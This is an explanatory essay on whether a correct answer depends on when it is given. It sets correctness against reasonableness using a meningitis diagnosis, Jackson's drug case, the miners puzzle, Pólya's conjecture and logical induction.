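# Does a correct answer depend on when it is given? Judging answers by the knowledge and time available

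## The question and the standards an answer can be judged by

People and machines often have to answer a question before they have gathered all the relevant information or worked out what it implies, so a later answer may differ from an earlier one. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed different ways to judge the earlier answer. One way is to compare it with the truth, or with a rule set in advance, and ignore how and when it was reached. Another is to ask whether the reasoner made good use of what it knew and the time it had.

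Suppose a young man arrives at an emergency department on a Monday evening with a fever, a stiff neck and a purple rash. Together these signs point to bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain that can kill within hours, although a virus occasionally causes the same signs. With about a minute to decide, the emergency doctor says "bacteria" and starts antibiotics. A week later a specialist, who has full laboratory results and time to study them, correctly says that a virus caused the illness. Many people would still say that the emergency doctor gave the right answer for that moment. They might mean that "bacteria" was literally correct on Monday, that it was a sensible thing to say, or only that nobody should blame her for it.

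### What changes between the two answers

Between the two answers, the facts about the patient can change, and so can the doctors' knowledge and the resources they have for thinking.

A change in the facts raises no difficulty, because the same words then express a different question. If the man picks up a second infection from a drip on Thursday, "What is causing his fever?" has a different answer on Friday than it had on Monday, just as "Who is the prime minister?" can have a different answer after an election. Adding a date removes the ambiguity. The emergency doctor and the specialist can then both try to answer the same question, "What was causing the fever on Monday evening?"

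Even with the date in place, the two doctors differ in what they know, because nobody had the laboratory results on Monday. They also differ in resources, meaning the time, memory and computing power a reasoner can spend on a problem before it must answer. A week brings both new information and time to think, but the two are distinct. If a colleague had handed the emergency doctor the specialist's whole file on Monday, she would have had the knowledge but not the time to read it. Herbert Simon drew the same distinction in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), which compares how economists and psychologists use the word "rational". He imagined an omniscient being that would never need to ask how efficient a computation is, because it would know every consequence of its premises as soon as somebody stated them. Everyone else is a bounded reasoner, a person or machine without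 enough resources to work out everything that follows from what it knows.

### The fixed standard

Computer science has the clearest version of a standard that takes no account of timing. In the process Pei Wang describes in *Case-by-Case Problem Solving* (2008), someone first writes a specification, which gives the required output for each input. Someone then designs an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that computes this mapping, and a programmer turns the algorithm into a program. In Wang's example, sorting, the specification pairs every list of comparable items with the same items in order. Quicksort is one algorithm that does this for all lists. For the input [3, 2, 4, 1], the required output is [1, 2, 3, 4].

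In this picture the computer resets its working environment after each run. If somebody submits the same input again later, then, as Wang, in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, puts it, the result should be exactly the same. (Wang describes all this in order to argue that intelligent problem solving is not computation in this sense.)

An output is correct here if it meets its specification, regardless of the method or effort that produced it. A child who shuffles four numbered cards into order by luck has produced a correct output. A program that sorts by swapping neighbours, if stopped after one pass through the list, will have turned [3, 2, 4, 1] into [2, 3, 1, 4]. This is closer to sorted, with two pairs in the wrong order instead of four, but it is still incorrect, even if there was a good reason to stop the program.

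When nobody has an algorithm that can solve a problem with the available resources, Wang notes, designers commonly relax the requirement, for example by accepting a satisfactory answer instead of the best one. A designer could also make the deadline part of the input. Either change creates a new specification, and whether an output meets it does not depend on when anyone asks.

Nobody writes a specification for the cause of a fever, but the truth does the same job there. A correct answer, then, is one that is true, or that matches what the problem's specification requires, whoever gives it and whenever. A reasonable answer is one that a competent reasoner could defend, given the knowledge and resources available when the answer was produced. A simple notation shows the difference:

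Correct(answer, question)

Reasonable(answer, question, knowledge, resources)

The brackets contain everything each verdict depends on. Once the answer and the question are fixed, the value of Correct never changes, but Reasonable also depends on what the reasoner knew and how long it had.

An answer can be reasonable but incorrect, or correct but unreasonable. Simon reports a type of experiment that shows both. Subjects saw a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols were X and 30% were 0, and earned a reward for each symbol they predicted correctly. Always predicting X would have made them right 70% of the time, but almost nobody did this. The subjects looked for patterns that were not there, guessed X about as often as it appeared, and were right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). When 0 came up, subjects who had predicted X were wrong even though they had chosen the more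 likely symbol, and subjects who had predicted 0 because of an imagined pattern were right without a good reason.

### Simon's two kinds of rationality

Simon wanted to explain why economists and psychologists seemed to misunderstand each other about rational behaviour. He argued that economists had mostly studied substantive rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the actor's goals within the situation's limits. Given the goals, the environment alone determines the rational choice, so the economist doesn't need to know anything about how the actor thinks.

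His illustration is the problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet. Let x₁ to xₙ be the amounts of n foods, none of them negative, and p₁ to pₙ their prices. The task is to minimise the total cost p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ while the diet supplies at least a minimum of each listed nutrient and keeps calories between a lower and an upper bound. This is a linear-programming problem, and standard methods such as the simplex algorithm solve it. Simon says that there is only one substantively rational solution. (Two diets could in principle tie on cost. Both would then be correct, and every dearer diet would still be incorrect.)

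Psychologists, by contrast, had mostly meant what Simon calls procedural rationality. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) restates the contrast as two questions: what we should believe or prefer, and how we should determine what to believe or prefer.

The contrast matters most where a best answer exists but finding it would take too much computation. The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The number of possible trips is finite, so checking them all would find the shortest. But with 20 cities there are about 60 million billion trips, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need nearly two years. With 25 cities it would need about ten million years. Simon concludes that there is no point in prescribing the substantively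 rational solution if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing effort. A theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions. Expert chess players also settle for good solutions. According to the studies Simon cites, they seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move, and they stop searching once a move looks good enough.

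Simon says outright that optimal routes exist. He objects to a theory of rationality that consists only of advice to take them. It would therefore be a mistake to cite him for the view that correctness itself changes with the reasoner's limits.

Procedural rationality is also not quite the same as reasonableness as defined above. Suppose the emergency doctor had said "bacteria" because a coin came up heads. The answer passes the test for a reasonable answer, because a competent doctor could have defended it, but it did not come from appropriate deliberation. Forcehimes (2025), in *A theory of assessability for reasonableness*, would count it as neither reasonable nor unreasonable, because on his account only things that reasoning has brought about in the right way can be assessed as either. Such cases are rare in practice, but they show that judging an answer and judging the thinking behind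 it require separate arguments.

### Three readings of "right at the time"

According to the strong reading, correctness itself depends on when the answer is given. "Bacteria" was the correct answer on Monday, and "virus" was the correct answer to the same dated question a week later. Supporting this reading would require a case in which the question, the facts and the specification stay the same, yet two conflicting answers are each correct at their own time. The remark that somebody "made the right call" is weak evidence, since people also say it when they mean only that the call was sensible. Practical questions look more promising, since a perfect answer to "What should I give this patient now?" is useless if it arrives next week. But that question seems to include the moment it is asked. If it does, a later question is a different one, and the notation above can represent both questions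 without any change to Correct.

The main worry is that the strong reading seems to make truth depend on ignorance. Nothing that happened during the week changed which microbe was in the patient's body on Monday. Only the uncertainty changed, and Simon remarks that uncertainty is in the mind of the beholder, not in the outside world. If "bacteria" was correct until the laboratory reported, the doctor could have kept her answer correct by not ordering the tests. Two doctors who knew different things at the same minute could also contradict each other and both be correct. On seeing the results, the emergency doctor would probably say she had been wrong about the cause, which does not fit the strong reading either.

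The two-standard reading avoids this. It holds that correctness is fixed, while reasonableness, a separate and genuine standard, depends on when the answer is given. The doctor's answer was incorrect on Monday and still is, but it was reasonable when she gave it. Cases would support this reading if a change in knowledge or time altered a competent judge's view of an answer, even though everyone agreed on whether it was correct. The judgement must also serve a purpose that praise and blame do not, and the obvious candidate is guidance. Someone who has a minute and cannot tell which answer is true can follow the advice "Go by the signs that most reliably separate bacteria from viruses", but not "Give the true answer". Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to Thorstad's book expresses the general idea that, even when capacities are limited and figuring things out is hard, there are more and less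 rational ways to apportion those capacities.

A defender of two standards has to explain why the standard of reasonableness matters, which is hard because any verdict on the doctor depends on what the judge treats as given. The judge might treat her one minute as given, but perhaps she could have telephoned a colleague, or the hospital could have employed a second doctor and given her ten minutes. Her tiredness may or may not count. Each choice yields a somewhat different standard, and it is not clear what makes one choice better than another. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (2023), Thorstad collects charges, which he attributes to Robert Pasnau and Jennifer Carr, that theories of this kind depend too much on context, convention or ordinary language. Carr defends ideal epistemology, the study of rational belief in abstraction from human cognitive limits. Thorstad replies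 with an account of bounded rationality modelled on cognitive science. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) answers Carr differently, arguing that idealised theory cannot provide robust norms by itself because somebody has to confirm that its results also hold in other contexts. These replies show that the charges are open to dispute, but a defender of two standards still has to say, in each case, which limits count and why.

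A stricter view, the excuse reading, holds that a wrong answer stays wrong by every standard and that the circumstances only reduce the blame. A related view is well developed in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief. Some epistemologists hold that people should believe only what they know. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* tests this rule on Dave, a brain in a vat who receives ordinary experiences from a machine and goes on believing he has hands. Dave breaks the rule because he does not know he has hands, but he seems blameless. Defenders of the rule reply that he has an excuse but no justification. Littlejohn defends this reply in *A justification for excuses* and elsewhere treats reasonableness as a crucial part of some standard excuses. On the excuse reading, then, calling a wrong answer "reasonable" can give a ground for withholding blame.

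The excuse reading would gain support from cases where calling an answer reasonable turns out to be a remark about the person who gave it. One way to test this is to consider an answer from something nobody blames, such as a sorting program. Simon calls computational mathematics a normative theory, one that ranks procedures by the computing effort they need. That seems to be a standard that doesn't involve blame. A defender of the excuse reading can reply that ranking procedures does not amount to judging the particular answer that one of them gave.

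Defenders of the excuse reading must also explain what a limited reasoner should have done instead. The emergency doctor could have guessed "virus" against the evidence, or waited and risked the patient's life. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* sets out an argument by Timothy Williamson that begins to answer this. He argues that a norm such as "keep your promises" generates two weaker norms. The first requires a person to be disposed to keep promises, and the second requires the person to do what somebody with that disposition would do in the circumstances. A person who breaks the original norm but satisfies the second weaker one has an excuse, and a better one if he or she also has the disposition. On this view, the emergency doctor did what a doctor disposed to give correct diagnoses would have done with only a minute available, so there was nothing else she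 should have said. But then her incorrect answer did satisfy a norm. The excuse reading still differs from the two-standard reading over whether that norm has any authority of its own, since Williamson derives all of its force from the original one.

Some philosophers think "excused" is too weak a word for someone who did everything right from their own point of view. *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* (2022) makes a related argument that in various cases the considerations that excuse people also directly affect what they morally ought to do. If lack of knowledge and lack of time are among those considerations, they affect what a person ought to do as well as how much that person is to blame.

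## A doctor who cannot tell which drug will cure

In the meningitis example, the specialist had both more information and more time than the emergency doctor. In an example the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, only information makes a difference. *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter 2011) quotes it. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. After studying the literature carefully, she believes drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. More time to think would not help, because nothing she knows favours one over the other. Suppose C is in fact the cure.

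### The best bet and the best drug

Let relief be worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1000. For simplicity, treat the relief from A as certain and B and C as equally likely to be the cure. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together:

A: 1 × 80 = 80

B: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −1000) = −450

C: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −1000) = −450

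Any competent physician would give A. But somebody who knew all the facts would rank C first, A second and B last. If B had been the cure, they would have ranked B first and A still second. So Jill can be certain, before she treats John, that A is not the best drug for him.

A reasonable answer is not always the reasoner's best guess at the correct one. The emergency doctor's "bacteria" was a best guess, but Jill chooses A even though it has no chance of being the best drug, while B and C each have a probability of one half. Kiesewetter notes Jackson's point that a rule of doing whatever is most likely to turn out best would not select A. Jill also has to consider how much she stands to gain or lose. With these values, she should give C only if the probability p that it is the cure is above about 98%, because 100p − 1000(1 − p) exceeds 80 only when p is greater than 1080/1100.

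*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) makes a similar point about a driver approaching a blind crossing on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best thing to do, but the driver should still slow down. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding might be fine, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes from best to worst.

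### Waiting for a test

Now suppose a laboratory test can identify the cure by tomorrow. Jill does not know whether the result will be B or C, but she knows she will then be able to cure John. If the delay lowers the value of the outcome by 5, perhaps because John has another uncomfortable night, waiting is worth 100 − 5 = 95, which is more than the 80 she would get by giving A now. If the delay lowers it by 30, perhaps because the complaint will spread, waiting is worth only 70 and she should give A now. The two options are equal when the delay lowers it by 20, which is the difference in value between a cure and relief.

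The test also has to be reliable enough to change what Jill does. If it were right only 95% of the time, giving the drug it picked would be worth (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1000) = 45. She would do better to give A regardless of the result, so she would have no reason to wait for it. If the test were right 99% of the time, the drug it picked would be worth 89, or 84 after subtracting 5 for the delay, which is slightly more than A.

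The answer to "Which drug will cure John?" is C both today and tomorrow. The reasonable thing for Jill to do changes from waiting, or giving A, to giving C. When the delay costs 5, giving A today is unreasonable even though A is the best of the three drugs on today's evidence, because Jill also had the option of not choosing a drug yet. (A delay spent working out a diagnosis from information already in hand has a cost of the same kind.)

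### The miners

Kolodny and MacFarlane use an example with the same structure, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Water is about to flood the shafts, and there are enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking one shaft sends all the water into the other. If the rescuers block neither, each shaft half fills and the lowest miner drowns. The last column below assumes that the two locations are equally likely.

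| Action | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if the miners are in B | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft, although they know that blocking one of them would save everybody. Blocking shaft A is the better choice only if the miners are more than 90% likely to be there.

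While deliberating, the rescuers might naturally accept that if the miners are in A, they ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B. This contradicts the sensible conclusion that they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", is valid for every "if" sentence. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2026) identifies this denial as one of two features they want in a theory of "ought". The other is that "ought" statements must be interpreted relative to a body of information. Philosophers disagree about whose information, if anyone's, matters.

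### "Ought" relative to the facts

According to objectivism, people ought to do what is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. G. E. Moore defended this view in 1912, and Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, defends it tentatively for moral wrongness. Graham takes the dispute to be about which kinds of facts make an action wrong or not. Objectivists point to facts other than the person's beliefs and evidence. On this view, Jill ought to give C even if nobody could have known that it was the cure.

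Objectivists still have to explain the obvious merits of drug A. Kiesewetter says that Moore, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Graham do so by separating what people ought to do from what they deserve praise or blame for. Jill would deserve blame for giving B or C, but it doesn't follow that she ought to give A.

That is close to the excuse reading, on which A is the wrong answer but Jill's ignorance excuses her. This would be an unusual excuse, because ignorance normally excuses people who do not realise they are doing the wrong thing, and an objectivist Jill knows that A is not what she ought to give. If she gave C on a hunch, she would be doing what she ought to do, yet she would deserve severe blame. To explain that blame, an objectivist has to find some fault in the choice of C other than incorrectness. The obvious fault is that the choice was unreasonable, which is what a defender of two standards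 would say.

Kiesewetter's main objection is that Jill could not use the objectivist's "ought" to decide what to do. Moore answered this kind of worry by saying that people can be justified in asserting what is probably true, even if it turns out to be false. But that answer does not cover Jill's case, because it is not even probable that A is the best drug. Kiesewetter adds that rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do. If Jill believed she ought not to give A and acted on that belief, she would take an even chance of killing John to cure a skin complaint. The argument depends on the premise that a single sense of "ought" settles deliberation. An objectivist could reject that premise and let a second standard guide Jill, but would then be accepting the two-standard reading.

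Muñoz and Spencer argue in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* that the objective "ought" does not always take priority, even when somebody knows what it requires. They use a version of the miners case with 100 miners, ten of whom will die if the rescuer blocks neither shaft. Their argument relies on the principle that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. For example, if you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France. The rescuer objectively ought to block the shaft that contains the miners, which entails blocking a shaft. So she knows that she objectively ought to block a shaft, but doing so would be reckless. Similarly, Jill knows that she objectively ought to give "B or C", but she should not act on that knowledge.

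The principle has well-known apparent counterexamples. If you ought to post a letter, it sounds odd to conclude that you ought to post it or burn it. Muñoz and Spencer reply that even if the principle sometimes fails, it holds for the objective "ought" in the miners case. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) challenges how they apply it, arguing that what a person objectively ought to do depends on her actual situation, and can differ from what she ought to do if she were given full information. That information would change the rescuer's situation by enabling her to pick the right shaft. So unless she would pick it by luck without the information, it is doubtful that "block a shaft" is good advice, even objectively.

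### "Ought" relative to the evidence

Michael Zimmerman recounts in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* that W. D. Ross held the objective view in *The Right and the Good* and rejected it in a later book. Zimmerman rejects it too. According to his alternative, the Prospective View, people ought to choose the best bet given the values at stake and their present evidence (Kiesewetter 2018, *What kind of perspectivism?*). In Jackson's case, the best bet is drug A.

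This supports the two-standard reading. C is the correct answer to "Which drug will cure John?", while A is the correct answer to "What should Jill give him, on her evidence?" The second question mentions her evidence, so new evidence changes the question, not the standard of correctness. Zimmerman thinks Jill is morally obliged to give A, which is a stronger claim than that giving A is reasonable.

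Jackson's example needs a middle option, one that is not the best but is much better than the worst. Kiesewetter points out that some moral theories have no room for such an option, because on them an action either conforms to the right rule or does not. The example therefore does not count against objectivist versions of those theories. Some utilitarians adopt expected value because they think it is impractical to tell people to bring about the best results. The philosopher Fred Feldman argues that the switch does not answer this worry. Jill could calculate easily because the example gave her the numbers, but few real doctors could assign a value to a death or an exact probability to a cure.

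### A better-informed adviser

Suppose Jill has just concluded, "I ought to give A." Her colleague Jack, who knows that C is the cure, then tells her, "No, you ought to give C." Jack seems both to be right and to be contradicting her.

An objectivist can explain why Jack is right. But if Jill were an objectivist, she would never have said that she ought to give A. She would have said that A was the sensible choice on her evidence, and Jack has no reason to deny that.

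Jack's statement is a problem for those who relate "ought" to Jill's evidence. It seems false, because on what she knows when he speaks, she ought to give A. Ross, following H. A. Prichard, suggested that Jack makes his statement true by making it, since his words give Jill new evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that Jack would then be talking about a different body of evidence and would not be disagreeing with her. The suggestion also fails if Jill has good reason to think that Jack is malicious, because then she cannot learn from his words which drug is the cure.

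Perhaps, then, Jill and Jack use "ought" in two senses, one tied to her evidence and the other to the facts. Both statements can then be true, but Jack no longer answers Jill's question. Kolodny and MacFarlane add that two senses would not be enough. They imagine an adviser who does not know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuers about how the water will flow. If the rescuers block neither shaft, a clay wall will collapse and seal off shaft A, sending all the water into B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide between the shafts, killing one miner wherever the miners are. If they block B, all the water will go into A. This adviser should say "Block A", since that guarantees nine survivors. But blocking A is not the best action given all the facts, because leaving both shafts open would save all ten miners if they are in A, and blocking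 B would save all ten if they are in B. It is also not the best action on the rescuers' evidence. The adviser would therefore need a third sense of "ought", and further advisers would need still more.

Kiesewetter reports two answers that Zimmerman has given to the problem of advice. In 2008 Zimmerman held that Jack might be morally justified in saying "You ought to give C" because of the good it would do, even though the statement was not true. This makes good advice look like a justified lie. In 2014 he proposed that Jill is really asking Jack what she would be obliged to do later if both of them did everything they ought to do in the meantime. Jack ought to tell her what he knows, and she would then be obliged to give C, so "C" is the true answer.

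Kiesewetter tests this proposal by imagining that Jack refuses to help. Jill knows that if both of them behaved as they should, she would end up giving B or C. So on Zimmerman's interpretation, she knows that A is the wrong answer to the question she asked Jack, even though a conscientious doctor in her position would give A. The question she asks Jack would therefore have to differ from the one she must answer for herself. Kiesewetter suggests leaving Jack's duties out of the question, so that it concerns only what Jill would be obliged to do if she did as she ought.

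In his own solution, what Jill ought to do at a given time depends on the evidence she has when she acts, not the evidence she has when somebody makes the judgement. If Jack tells her about C before she treats John, "You ought to give C" is true when he says it, and she can sensibly reply that she was wrong to think she ought to give A. If she cannot hear Jack, or has good reason to distrust him, she ought to give A. If she distrusts him for no good reason, she ought to give C, because a doctor who used her evidence properly would believe him.

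Kiesewetter refines this view to allow for people who can look for more evidence. On the refined view, what Jill ought to do later depends on the evidence she would have by then if she looked for it as she should. Suppose that on Monday evening she can order the test, which would delay treatment and make the outcome worse by 5, and that she must treat John by Tuesday afternoon. She ought to order it, so it is already true on Monday that she ought to give C on Tuesday, although she can't yet know this. But if she fails to order the test, it is too late by Tuesday morning, and she ought to give A that afternoon.

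Here the sentence "Jill ought to give C on Tuesday afternoon" is true on Monday and false on Tuesday morning. Kiesewetter compares it to "A has a new haircut", which can be true today and false in two months because its truth depends on a time that the speaker leaves unstated. Once we add that time, there are two questions, one about what Jill ought to do as of Monday and one about what she ought to do as of Tuesday morning. So the change only seems to be what the strong reading predicts. The facts have also changed, because by Tuesday morning she has missed her chance to run the test.

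If Jack had kept quiet, "I ought to give A" would have been true, so Jill would have had a correct answer without his information. Kiesewetter argues that the information still helps her because she wants John to get better, as well as to reach a true conclusion about what she ought to do. He compares this to belief. Someone who does not know how a fair coin has landed should believe neither "heads" nor "tails", even though one of them is true and she cares about the truth. In the same way, Jill aims at what is actually best for John, but her evidence settles what she ought to do. This is a reason to keep both standards in the two-standard reading.

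### "Ought" relative to whoever assesses it

*Relativism* (2011), by the philosopher John MacFarlane, defines relativism as the view that some assertions or beliefs are accurate only relative to a context of assessment, the situation of the person judging them. For instance, when Maria says that Joe might be in Boston, George may disagree because he knows that Joe is just down the hall. In the preface to his 2014 book, MacFarlane says the interesting divide is between views that let truth vary with the context of assessment and views that do not.

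For a relativist, "Jill ought to give A" expresses the same claim whoever says it. The claim is true when assessed with Jill's information and false when assessed with Jack's. Jack therefore contradicts Jill, and he can speak without first predicting whether she will believe him. When she learns what he knows, she should take back her claim.

Of these positions, relativism comes closest to the strong reading, because the question and the facts stay the same while the verdict on an answer changes. The notation would need a third item:

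Correct(answer, question, assessor's information)

But the added item concerns the person judging the answer, not when Jill gave it. Jill's Monday answer can be correct as she assesses it on Monday and incorrect as she assesses it on Tuesday. She cannot say on either day that the correct answer to the same question is A on Monday and C on Tuesday. Relativism about "ought" also does not affect the question of which drug will cure John.

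Kiesewetter objects that relativism allows many incompatible truths about what a person ought to do at a single time. Bronfman and Dowell (2014), in *The Language of Reasons and Ought*, argue that relativism is unnecessary. They defend a standard approach in linguistics that goes back to Angelika Kratzer. On this approach, "ought" picks out what happens in the best of the relevant possibilities, and the conversation's context helps determine which possibilities are relevant and how to rank them. Jill and Jack could then both be talking about what is best given the information they have between them. Kolodny and MacFarlane had already argued against this approach. Someone can correct Jill even if nobody expected that person to have relevant information, but if her "ought" covers what every possible adviser might know, she has no good grounds for saying that she ought to give A.

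More recent work gives reason to doubt how much the exchange between Jill and Jack can prove. Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, treats moral advice as a distinctive speech act and focuses on its aim of guiding deliberation. If advice has that aim, Jack's words could succeed as advice even if they did not contradict anything Jill said. Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, argues that even if there are truths about what people ought to do, the central question in deliberation is not about them. If he is right, settling the meaning of "ought" would not answer the question Jill faces.

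The positions differ again if Jack arrives on Wednesday, after Jill has given A, and says, "You ought to have given C." An objectivist would call this true. Kiesewetter would call it false, because what Jill ought to have done depends on the evidence she had when she had to act, and counting information she might gain years later would go against the spirit of his view. A simple form of relativism would make the statement true as assessed by Jack, which looks like judging Jill with hindsight. However, Kiesewetter reports that Kolodny and MacFarlane, in an unpublished companion paper, seem to accept that the agent's evidence can be what matters when advice is impossible. A relativist who accepts this can agree that Jill did what she ought to have done, but then the verdict on her choice no longer depends on what the person judging it knows.

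## A mathematical claim that has not yet been proved

Jill could not have found the cure by thinking harder, but thinking alone can settle many mathematical questions, and the truth stays the same however long that takes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of uncertainty somebody could have about a computer's output when she knows exactly which program it runs. The uncertainty is empirical if the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, because she has to find out how the coin landed. It is logical if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, because she only has to do the calculation.

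### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya wrote about a pattern in the number of prime factors that whole numbers have, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. At least half of the whole numbers up to any limit above 1 seemed to have an odd number of prime factors. Mathematicians state this with the Liouville function λ(n), which is −1 if n has an odd number of prime factors and +1 if it has an even number. (The number 1 has none, so λ(1) = 1.) Let L(x) be the sum λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(x). Pólya's conjecture is that L(x) is never above zero for any x of 2 or more.

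| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ(n) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| L(n) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Number theorists cared about the pattern because of its link to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about where the zeta function equals zero. *Sign Changes of the Liouville function on quadratics* (2011) recounts that Pólya showed the hypothesis would follow if L(x) eventually stopped changing sign. He seems not to have asserted the conjecture now named after him.

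The first exception is 906,150,257, so anyone who checked the numbers in order and stopped sooner found no exceptions. Someone who began in January 1919 and checked one number every second, day and night, would have reached that number in 1947.

Doubts came from theory instead. In 1942 A. E. Ingham proved that the conjecture has a strange consequence, described in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (Humphries, 2011). If the conjecture were true, some of the positive imaginary parts of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros could be multiplied by integers, not all zero, to give a sum of exactly zero. Nobody had any reason to expect this. Humphries says it was no major surprise when C. Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958. Tanaka found the smallest counterexample in 1980.

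Haselgrove also proved that L(x) changes sign infinitely often, according to *Sign Changes of the Liouville function on quadratics*. That rules out even the weaker claim from which Pólya derived the Riemann hypothesis. (*On variants of Pólya's conjecture* (2026) describes this point as unknown, apparently by oversight.)

### Reasonable confidence in a false claim

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the checking was worth. Suppose a mathematician in the 1920s starts out undecided, at 50%. She thinks that if there is an exception, the first one is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 20. She then learns that the pattern holds for every number of up to eight digits, which leaves 12 of the 20 possible lengths. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her a new confidence of

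0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 12/20) = 62.5%.

Nearly a hundred million successful checks have raised confidence by only 12.5 percentage points. A colleague who thinks the first exception would have at most nine digits should reach 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/9) = 90% on the same evidence. A competent mathematician could have defended either starting assumption, so more than one degree of confidence was reasonable.

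Ingham's theorem should have made both of them less confident in 1942, even though the conjecture had passed every check and nobody had observed anything new. From 1958, anyone who could follow Haselgrove's proof, or had good reason to trust the people who could, should have been almost certain that the conjecture was false. Tanaka's number hardly affected that confidence, but it gave people with a computer a much more direct way to confirm the result.

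The correct answer to "Is Pólya's conjecture true?" has always been "no". A mathematician who had to answer yes or no could have defended "yes" in 1935, but by 1960 a well-informed mathematician could not. A student who said "no" in 1935 because he disliked his number theory lecturer would have been correct but not reasonable.

Intuitionism does not support the strong reading, which needs two conflicting answers that were each correct at their own time. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, hold that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it, and some of them take this to mean that it becomes true when somebody proves it. On that view, an unproved statement is not yet true, so "yes" was not the correct answer in 1935, and the most that could have changed in 1958 is that "no" became correct.

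### Logical omniscience

The calculation above breaks a rule of standard probability theory. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A logical truth follows from any statement, so it must have probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so anyone who follows the theory perfectly must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

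The axioms of arithmetic imply that L(906,150,257) is above zero, which contradicts Pólya's conjecture. Anyone certain of the axioms in 1919 should therefore have given the conjecture a probability of 0. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

A common argument for the requirement is about betting. A person who is 60% confident in the conjecture should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is true. If the conjecture is false, the ticket is worthless whatever happens in the world, so she is bound to lose her 60 cents. A bet or set of bets that looks fair to somebody but guarantees her a loss is called a Dutch book, and defenders of the standard theory think a rational person would never be vulnerable to one.

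Ian Hacking replied in 1967 that the argument proves less than this. Nobody in 1935 knew the ticket was worthless, so nobody could have set out to exploit the buyer. Hacking proposed a weaker rule, under which a person has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it is one. In the same year, the statistician L. J. Savage pointed out that under the standard rule, someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would first have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than she could win.

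I. J. Good, another statistician, had recognised the problem by 1950 and suggested a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. He later wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. One of his examples was chess, where ten minutes of analysis can raise a player's probability that a move will win, although nothing on the board has changed.

These proposals permit the undecided mathematician's 50%, but Hacking's rule also permits many other probabilities. Someone could be almost sure, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 9. She would violate no logical relation she knew about, as long as she gave the other nine digits correspondingly low probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the standard rule leaves open which probabilities a person should have before a claim is proved. Part of an answer, which they trace to Savage, is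 that a reasoner without relevant knowledge should go by how often similar claims are true. For a distant digit of π, that gives each possible value a probability of about 10%.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a more general answer called logical induction, which they describe as a partial solution. It uses an imaginary market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ), between 0 and 1, at which anyone may buy or sell shares in φ. A price of 0.5 means the reasoner is 50% confident that φ is true.

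A separate program, the deductive process, slowly publishes theorems. It might publish everything with a one-line proof on day 1, everything with a two-line proof on day 2, and so on. The reasoner revises its prices each day, aiming to get them right before the deductive process proves or disproves the claims.

Programs called traders test the prices. Each trader takes the prices as input and computes how many shares to buy or sell. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader must also be efficiently computable, which means roughly that the number of steps it needs on day n must not exceed some fixed power of n, such as n³.

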